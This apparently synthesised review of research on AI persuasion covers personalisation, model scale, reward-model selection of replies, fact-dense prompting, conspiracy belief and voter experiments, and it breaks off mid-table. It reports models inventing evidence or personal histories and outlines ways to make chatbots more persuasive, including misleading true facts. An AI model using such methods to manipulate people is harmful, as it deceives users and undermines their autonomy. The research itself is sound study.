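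The chatbots in these two studies did not try to change anyone's mind, so neither study tested whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues also designed their study to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 7.5 points, about 17 times the benefit of personalisation in the 707-issue experiments.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o try to persuade Americans in conversations about transgender rights. They instructed it to frame its arguments in terms of the moral values each person had reported in a questionnaire. The control group had no conversation. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the chatbot felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale. A week later, the estimates were between 1.6 and 3.8 points,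 and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. More than half the participants had dropped out by then.

The experiment had no untailored conversation, so it can't show what the tailoring contributed. The transcripts show less tailoring than intended. GPT-4o relied most on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person valued, and only 36% of conversations drew mainly on the person's own top two values. Closer matches were associated with larger immediate changes, with a gap of nearly 5 points between no match and a full match, but not with any further difference a week later. Because the experiment did not randomly assign how close the match was, Crabtree and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive. People who engage readily with a chatbot may both reveal their values and change their minds more easily.

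The small estimate for personalisation therefore applies to what researchers have tested, which is mostly models guessing how to use demographic data. A chatbot provider would not have to guess, because it could test which approaches work on which users, as Tappin and colleagues did with ads, and keep refining them over millions of conversations. Besides tailoring its messages, it could use what it knows about users to decide whom to approach and when. The campaigns that changed votes late in a general election put most of their effort into finding persuadable people.

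To settle the question, an experiment would give everyone the same persuasive chatbot for several weeks and randomise only whether it remembered them. A third group's chatbot could use its memory for small talk but not for its arguments, which would separate the effect of feeling known from that of better-chosen arguments. Detecting a 2-point benefit would take about 2,500 people per group at the final survey, which should come some weeks after the last conversation. A benefit of that size that grew with each week of use would be good reason to abandon the 0.43 figure for any AI system with detailed information about its users.

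## Do more capable models persuade more?

Giving many AI models the same persuasion task and comparing how much they change people's views is one way to tell whether the audience or the persuader limits persuasion. Larger models persuade more, but how developers train and instruct a model can matter as much as a hundredfold increase in the computing power behind it.

### The 707-issue experiments

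*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test, and also produced the 0.43-point estimate for personalisation. It collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one political issue, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They had to stay for two turns to earn a fixed fee and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, which took nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

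The 19 models ranged from some small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most capable available in May 2025. The researchers randomised which model each person talked to and which of eight persuasion strategies it followed. They also varied whether the model had personal data or extra training in persuasion. Under 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned a model and strategy, too few to change the main results.

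The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the overall effect is 0.38 SD, far above the averages for nudges and campaign ads. The comparison with ads is loose, because a nine-minute conversation about a policy is very different from a 30-second ad about a famous candidate. Both this figure and the ad figures measure immediate effects, and more than half of GPT-4o's effect had disappeared a month later.

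To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data. They fitted a statistical model to one part of the data to find which combinations changed minds most, then used it to predict the effects of the remaining conversations. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, people moved by 15.9 points on average, or 26.1 if they had disagreed at the start. Because each prediction came from other conversations, this method does not simply select the people who happened to move furthest. But with only 500 conversations and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance could put the 15.9-point estimate off by about two points either way.

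### Size, training and choosing among replies

A common measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. To isolate the effect of compute, Hackenburg and colleagues took open models of different sizes and gave them all the same post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. Among these, ten times more compute added 1.83 points. Across all 17 models in the comparison, it added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the models that had their developers' own post-training, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The four most recent models do not line up by size at all:

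| Model | Estimated training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 9.1 |

*Effects in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group.*

In a direct comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.59 points, a model would need about 160 times more compute to gain that much. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, although they could not see what OpenAI had changed. If they are right, an update to a widely used chatbot made it about 40% more persuasive, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

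The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Further training the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Using a second AI system to choose among replies worked better, adding 2.32 points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it. The researchers trained this system, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest.

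According to the preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The Llama model is small enough for such people to run, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A small propaganda group would need substitutes for both the reward model and the data.

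The same method added only 0.63 points to the commercial models, which already averaged 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models generate such similar replies that using a reward model to choose among them makes little difference.

### Single messages

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests a smaller benefit from model size. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. They recruited 25,982 Americans, most of whom read a single message. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, about as much as one written by a person. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the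 most capable models in the experiment.

The "diminishing returns" in the title depend partly on how one measures size. In the planned analysis, each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count added 1.26 points. A tenfold increase in parameters is 2.3 of these units, so it adds 2.9 points. This is a larger gain than a tenfold increase in training compute produced in the conversation experiments. The returns diminish because each further 2.9 points requires ten times as many parameters as the last. The gains in conversation diminish in the same way.

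The two studies differ on whether these gains continue. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several curves, and the one that fitted best levels off. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 points. But the straight line on the logarithmic scale fitted almost as well, with an average prediction error of 1.47, compared with 1.40 for the best curve. Another curve, with an error of 1.51, implies that future models could gain as much as 5 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the data don't show which curve will hold for models much larger than those tested.

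The curve may level off because the largest models already write coherently, stay on topic and argue for the correct side. The smallest models often failed at this basic task. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for whether a model could do it, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. This is a correlation, so some other ability that comes with size might explain it. But the explanation would also fit the conversation experiments, where compute clearly helped in a group that included very small models and had no clear effect among the models that developers had post-trained.

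The 5.8 points are an average change in agreement with a policy statement, not a swing in votes. Yet Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, warned in its account of the study that a 5-point swing across millions of voters can decide elections.

In the 707-issue experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 persuaded people more in conversation than with a 200-word message. A message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 points on a base of 6.1 would be 48%.

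Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear advantage for conversation. The results may differ because they designed their conversations to make people think harder about the issue, while many of the models in the 707-issue experiments were meant to supply as many facts as possible.

### Information density and accuracy

The 707-issue experiments tested eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to a person's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Presenting a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective. Models told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models given only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral appeals or deep canvassing did worse than those given the basic instruction.

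Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

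The 500 most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for 5.1 points of the 6.5-point gap between the two groups.

The number of claims explains the reward model's effect less well. The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should add about 0.35 points, but their effect rose by 2.32 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a better choice of claims. The strategies also differed in more than the number of facts, so the 0.30 points may partly reflect tone or length.

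More direct evidence comes from experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), where human experts, after coaching, could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

The most persuasive models also made more false claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 707-issue experiments, and its ratings again agreed closely with those of fact-checkers. It put 81% of the claims on the accurate half of its scale. Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also reduced its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points.

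In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. These conversations each contained roughly seven false claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five. The false claims might have made the conversations more persuasive, or they might be a by-product of making so many claims.

The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of making models more persuasive, rather than a cause of their persuasiveness. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, and its estimated effect was 0.7 points lower. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive either. Training the open models on successful conversations made them about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less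 persuasive.

The experiment with deliberate fabrication was a weak test because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or about half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The comparison across conditions covers a much wider range in the number of false claims, but the researchers did not randomise that number directly. If the by-product explanation is right, a persuader could leave out the falsehoods and lose little persuasive power. Rules requiring chatbots to be accurate would then protect people from false beliefs but hardly reduce a chatbot's ability to change their minds.

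### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people, in August and November 2025. Each participant considered a US proposal for either a $15 minimum wage or cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The study measured the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position afterwards, so its results are not directly comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

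On immigration, talking to a chatbot raised this share by 20.3 percentage points, and watching a 30- to 60-second campaign-style video raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised it by 13.6 points. Chen and colleagues compared this with 5.9 points for an ad in an earlier experiment, a figure they had adjusted from 9.7 to account for differences between the two groups of participants. The earlier experiment had found no significant difference between ads and an older Claude model, and Chen and colleagues conclude that progress in AI has made models substantially more persuasive.

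That conclusion depends on comparing different experiments. A somewhat better test uses Grok 4, the only model in both of the 2025 experiments, as a yardstick. All three of the other developers had a newer model in November, and in each case it was further ahead of Grok 4 than the August model had been:

| Model | Lead over Grok 4, immigration | Lead over Grok 4, minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 3.6 | 3.2 |
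| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 3.2 | 2.9 |

*Difference in the share of people persuaded, in percentage points, calculated from Chen and colleagues' results.*

Each lead has a margin of error of roughly three or four points, so only the overall pattern means much. The experiments also differed in that the chatbots always argued against a person's existing view in November but not in August, and some models may be better at that than others.

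Chen and colleagues gave half the chatbots the information instruction from the 707-issue experiments, but this time it made no difference on average. In November it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it lowered Gemini 3's from 15.9 to 13.6 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. It had also lowered GPT-4.1's effect in August.

Chen and colleagues rank Claude as the most persuasive model, but that ranking averages results across the two instructions. Anyone trying to persuade people would use the instruction that worked better for their model, and on that basis GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were equally persuasive.

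To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no significant association with how much people changed their views. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this most when given the plain instruction. But chatbots may suggest a petition mainly to people who are already being persuaded. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was rather than how many claims a chatbot made, so they do not directly contradict the earlier finding. They suggest that asking a model for more facts can make it use other persuasive techniques less.

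Salvi and colleagues' sponsored-book experiment found no significant differences between five models, but this is only weak evidence that models persuade equally well. With about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. When the chatbots had to hide their aim, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 28.7% to 50.6% across models.

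### An extrapolation and its limits

Hackenburg and colleagues put the average effect of the most capable models of early 2025 at 10.6 points. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.59 points, a model with *k* times as much compute would move people by

10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points.

A hundredfold increase in compute would raise the persuasive effect from 10.6 to 13.8 points, with a range of 12.7 to 14.9 from uncertainty in the slope (the gain per tenfold increase in compute) alone. Doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take nearly five million times more compute. The slope for models with developers' own post-training is 0.32 points, which would put the effect at only 11.2 points after a hundredfold increase. For a system built to persuade as strongly as possible, the same increase would raise the effect from 15.9 to 19.1 points, if the gains from scale and from the other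 methods simply add up.

More capable models may not persuade more, because there could be a ceiling on how far a conversation can move people. Someone who starts at 80 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 20, and people may also resist going far beyond what they already believe. The reward model helped the commercial models much less, which would be consistent with a ceiling. The limit on how much information people can absorb would be too. At 0.30 points per claim, moving someone another 10 points would require about 33 more claims, which they would have to absorb in the same nine minutes.

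Outside an experiment, people are likely to stop paying attention sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important constraint, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations with an AI. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong results in studies have not translated into persuasion in the real world. A more capable model does not solve the problem of limited attention unless it is also better at attracting people and keeping them talking.

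The extrapolation could also be too low. It treats future models as larger versions of those from early 2025, but the biggest jump in the data came from post-training, and the formula can't predict the next such jump. An experiment with a single short conversation also can't measure what a stronger model might achieve by planning over weeks or choosing whom to approach.

Experiments also lag well behind model releases. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes AI's persuasive abilities as much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. The June 2026 experiments against human experts included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but earlier studies tested only models from 2025 or before.

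Linch also thinks experiments may understate what a model can do. In OpenAI's tests, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those written by users of a Reddit debating forum. When researchers secretly used GPT-4o on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile for changing people's minds, partly by inventing personal histories. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is only weak evidence of how much controlled tests can understate a model's persuasiveness.

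A threat estimate could reasonably use 9.4 points for the immediate effect of a typical persuasive conversation with a model from early 2025, and 15.9 points for a conversation using the best methods tested. Models from late 2026 could exceed both figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still does not include persuasion among the tracked categories. An update like the one that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive could therefore reach users long before anyone measured its effect.

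## Conversations about candidates and conspiracy theories

Conversations with AI have shifted both voters' choice of presidential candidate and people's belief in conspiracy theories, though by very different amounts. Both are thought to be very hard to change. In field experiments, contacting voters late in a campaign had about zero effect, and psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by distrust or group identity, which briefly presenting evidence should not change.

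### Voters in three countries

In December 2025, *Nature* published the main experiments on voters, by Hause Lin and colleagues. In the months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates over three rounds of messages. They also randomised whether the conversation was about policy or the candidates' personal qualities. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

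Vargiu and Nai (2025), who were two of the study's referees, report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality. The candidate's opponents moved further than supporters, partly because supporters near the end of the scale had little room left to move.

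Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found the same pattern, though the effects differed in size. They also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, with 501 people in the week before the vote. The shift there was roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

These results help explain why campaigns have so little effect. The average presidential ad immediately moves people by 0.8 points, and a conversation moved them about three times as much in a race where voters supposedly had nothing left to learn. New information evidently helps persuade voters. But the much larger effect on the ballot measure suggests that party loyalty and familiarity with the candidates still prevent most of the persuasion that would otherwise occur.

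### Points on a scale and votes

*Nature* also published the referees' reports on the manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint, since someone who moves from 100 to 98 still votes the same way. Vargiu and Nai added that the scale forces people to weigh one candidate against the other, so a score of 50 could mean liking both, disliking both or not caring. The referees also noted that the study did not measure real behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

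The sample may have been unusually open to persuasion. People who agree to talk to a chatbot for several minutes on a survey site are less distracted, and perhaps less cynical, than most voters during a campaign.

A less convincing objection was that the researchers reported more than 40 models without correcting for multiple comparisons. One referee argued that a correction would bring the effects closer to those of earlier human persuasion, but a correction only makes it harder for results to count as significant. It doesn't shrink the estimates. It does weaken the secondary findings, such as some of the differences between groups of voters, but the same referee called the immediate persuasion effect "clear".

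About 34% of the US effect, or 0.7 to 1 point, remained after 41 days. A threat estimate for a presidential race should therefore use an effect of 2 to 3 scale points immediately after a conversation and about 1 point after six weeks. Neither figure is a share of votes.

### Conspiracy believers

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the first large test of AI conversations about conspiracy theories in *Science* in 2024. Each participant described a theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model summarized this in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then argued against the theory, responding to the participant's reasons, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the conversations reduced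 belief by 0.79 and 1.15 SD in the two experiments, and these effects had not changed substantially two months later.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 (18%), while the control group's fell by 1.4 points. Of the participants who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

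Conspiracy beliefs seem to be about as easy to move as ordinary policy opinions, which is surprising given their reputation. The difference from the control group was 13 points, and in the 707-issue experiments, people who began by disagreeing with the chatbot moved 15.2 points. The conspiracy effect looks much larger in standard deviations (0.88 SD), largely because the analysis included only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, so their starting answers had a standard deviation of only about 15 points. With the 25 points used elsewhere in this comparison of persuasion studies, the same effect would be about 0.52 SD.

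The AI Trials Observatory is Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg's review of randomised trials, which they plan to keep updating. Its first release, in November 2026, found an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 SD across nine trials, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). This is the best single figure for the effect of such a conversation, but it covers only conspiracy beliefs and should not be used as an estimate for AI persuasion in general.

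Publication bias is probably a smaller problem here than it was for nudges. The GPT-5.2 experiment had 336 people in the treated group and 203 in the control group, enough for any effect above about 0.17 SD to be significant. If the true effect is near 0.45 SD, nearly every trial of that size will produce a significant result, so a preference for publishing such results will hardly inflate the average. However, overlapping teams ran several of the best-known trials, so a weakness in their shared method could affect many results at once. The participants had also volunteered for online surveys, which the most committed believers may avoid.

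### Removing one ingredient at a time

There are several possible reasons why the conversations work. People might defer to a machine they consider neutral, warm to a patient listener, or find the evidence convincing. *Just the Facts* tested these by changing one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard | 10.9 |
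| People told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

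*Points on a 0 to 100 scale, before minus after.*

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot still called the theory false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect, so warmth or a neutral image may still contribute. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources, precision and logic all at once. But Costello and colleagues have good grounds for saying that evidence is the main reason the conversations persuade people. Brief replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well, which suggests that relevance matters more than the number of facts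 once a conversation has enough of them.

Trust in AI made a modest difference. Each step up a seven-point trust scale added about 2 points to the effect, but people well below average in trust still changed their beliefs by nearly 11 points. In a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues, belief fell by a similar amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Another study, described in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, found that believing the AI was a human expert increased belief change, while believing it was ChatGPT did not. The two results differ on whether presenting the AI as a human expert increases the effect, but neither suggests that people change their beliefs because they are talking to a machine.

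Facts help persuade voters too. Lin and colleagues rated their chatbots on 27 persuasion strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success. That finding was weak evidence by itself because the chatbots had been told to be polite and factual, as Vargiu and Nai objected in their referee report. In a more convincing, direct test, the researchers stopped chatbots from using facts and evidence, and the effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

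In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite their instructions, and accuracy did not predict how persuasive a chatbot was.

### Raising belief instead of lowering it

If people respond to whatever looks like evidence, a chatbot should also be able to talk them into a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each chose a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false.

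After researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards, the chatbot raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions, so its safeguards made no noticeable difference. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than those against it.

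Debunking a conspiracy theory did produce large shifts more often than promoting one, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7%.

Telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect when promoting conspiracies to 4.6 points but barely changed its effect when refuting them. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was meant to promote. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its effect, largely by choosing true but misleading facts. For example, a chatbot can list real government cover-ups and leave out the evidence against the alleged one.

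This qualifies the finding from the 707-issue experiments that a persuader could drop falsehoods without losing much persuasiveness. That is plausible for a policy with true arguments on both sides. A persuader promoting a false claim loses more persuasiveness by sticking to the truth, but far from all of it.

Newer models varied widely when they had permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Share of claims that were false |
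|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead of following its instructions. The other three models raised belief more than GPT-4o had, although this comparison is between separately recruited groups. Of those three, the model that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, which is further reason to doubt that chatbots are persuasive because they lie.

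Participants were less willing to share their new beliefs than to adopt them. In the experiment with the newer models, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory reduced the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that proportion by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. People may fear for their reputation if they post something that turns out to be false. Propagandists who rely on converts to spread their message should therefore expect it to spread less than the belief figures imply.

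### How long the effects last

Persistence, the share of an immediate effect that remains later, ranges from about a third to nearly all in these experiments. Velez and colleagues had nearly 3,000 people discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced, in summer 2026, before the main part of their field experiment with an everyday chatbot began. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and the effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later.

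| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory (2024 study) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| UK policy issues (GPT-4o) | 1 month | Under half |
| US presidential candidates | 41 days | 34% |

The social media figure is rough, since the later effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18 SD. Simple forgetting can't explain the whole pattern, because the effect with the longest follow-up faded least.

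Competing messages may explain part of the difference. Voters hear from the other side every day of a campaign, whereas someone who has stopped believing the moon landing was fake may never hear a new argument that it was. But effects on UK policy opinions also shrank by more than half in a month, and there cannot have been active campaigns on all of the hundreds of issues involved.

Another explanation is that people were making different kinds of judgement. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and one good piece of evidence can remove a person's main reason for believing it. A preference for a candidate or policy depends on many considerations, and a conversation may only make some of them more prominent for a while. Using facts is not enough to make an effect last, since the chatbots used facts in both kinds of conversation. If this explanation is right, people should remember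 a new fact about a candidate long after their preference has drifted back. An experiment could test this by tracking both memory and preference in the same people.

Costello and colleagues could not measure how long AI-promoted conspiracy beliefs last, because for ethical reasons they corrected the false claims straight after measuring belief. We therefore can't assume that these beliefs last as long as AI corrections do. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. That is encouraging, but a real victim would have to come across a correction and be willing to read it.

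### Do people just give the answer they think is wanted?

Participants in a survey experiment can usually guess what the researchers hope to find, and some may adjust their answers to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a serious worry here because people rate the same statement twice, a few minutes apart, with an obvious attempt at persuasion in between.

Some of the evidence usually offered to show that participants really changed their minds is weak. The changes were still there after two months, which makes mere politeness less likely, but participants may have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. The success of corrections is also ambiguous. One participant's belief in a theory about chemtrails went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then to 10 after the correction. That participant may have been responding to evidence or agreeing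 with whoever spoke last.

Costello and colleagues defend their results by citing earlier research that found little sign of demand effects in online experiments. They also argue that a wish to please should have affected the mock posts as much as the belief ratings, yet promoting a theory changed the ratings far more than the posts. This argument holds only if pleasing the researchers is equally easy in both cases. Moving a slider is easier than saying one would publicly endorse a conspiracy theory, so a polite participant might do only the first.

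The experiments in *Just the Facts* provide better evidence. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made the desired answer more obvious, yet the estimated effect was slightly smaller. However, the experiment could not have reliably detected a modest increase.

The version without facts is even more informative. The chatbot still told people that their theory was false, so anyone who wanted to please it knew what to say, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. If politeness has the same effect in both versions, it accounts for at most about a third of the 10.9-point fall in the standard conversation. Its share could be larger if people find it easier to give way politely when they have heard a respectable reason.

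The same reasoning applies to voters. If removing the facts more than halves the effect, politeness should account for less than half of it. If that proportion also holds in the United States, more than 1 to 1.5 of the 2 to 3 points would be a real change in how people saw the candidates, at least on the day of the conversation.

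## AI against expert persuaders, and persuasion to act

On the evidence available in 2025, language models persuaded people about as well as other people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 SD in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, had earlier found no overall difference across 121 experiments on older AI communicators, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists.

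The 2025 average soon became outdated because it combined very different comparisons. Of its 12 estimates, five were based on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message rather than a conversation. Two measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed their opinion. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nearly half the participants were in two experiments that compared it with campaign ads rather than with a person in conversation.

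The 12 estimates also differed by much more than chance would explain. In an analysis that included model, subject and format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 SD higher in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis fitted six parameters to 12 estimates, so the result is only suggestive. One test suggested publication bias, while trim-and-fill found no sign of missing results, but both are weak evidence with so few estimates.

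One of the seven studies had already found a clear advantage for AI. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding, tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a difference of about 0.38 SD.

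Claude's lead over human persuaders was 10 percentage points when it argued for a wrong answer and 3 when it argued for a right one. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, although some of them would have got those questions wrong anyway. Claude's influence declined during the quiz and the human persuaders' did not, apparently because people noticed Claude was unreliable. The decline is mildly reassuring about AI systems that advise their overseers, but only when the overseers find out which advice was bad.

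Skilled opponents did better against older models. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Independent raters decided the winners, so the contest measured debating quality more than the power to change minds.

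### The contest with experts

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much harder test of newer models, with 18,978 text conversations in four experiments. In the first three, people rated one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to rely on information.

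The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders, and the best performers in each could win up to £1,000. For the first group, they ran a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. The second group were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and each got about eight hours of paid research time. The third group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

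| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
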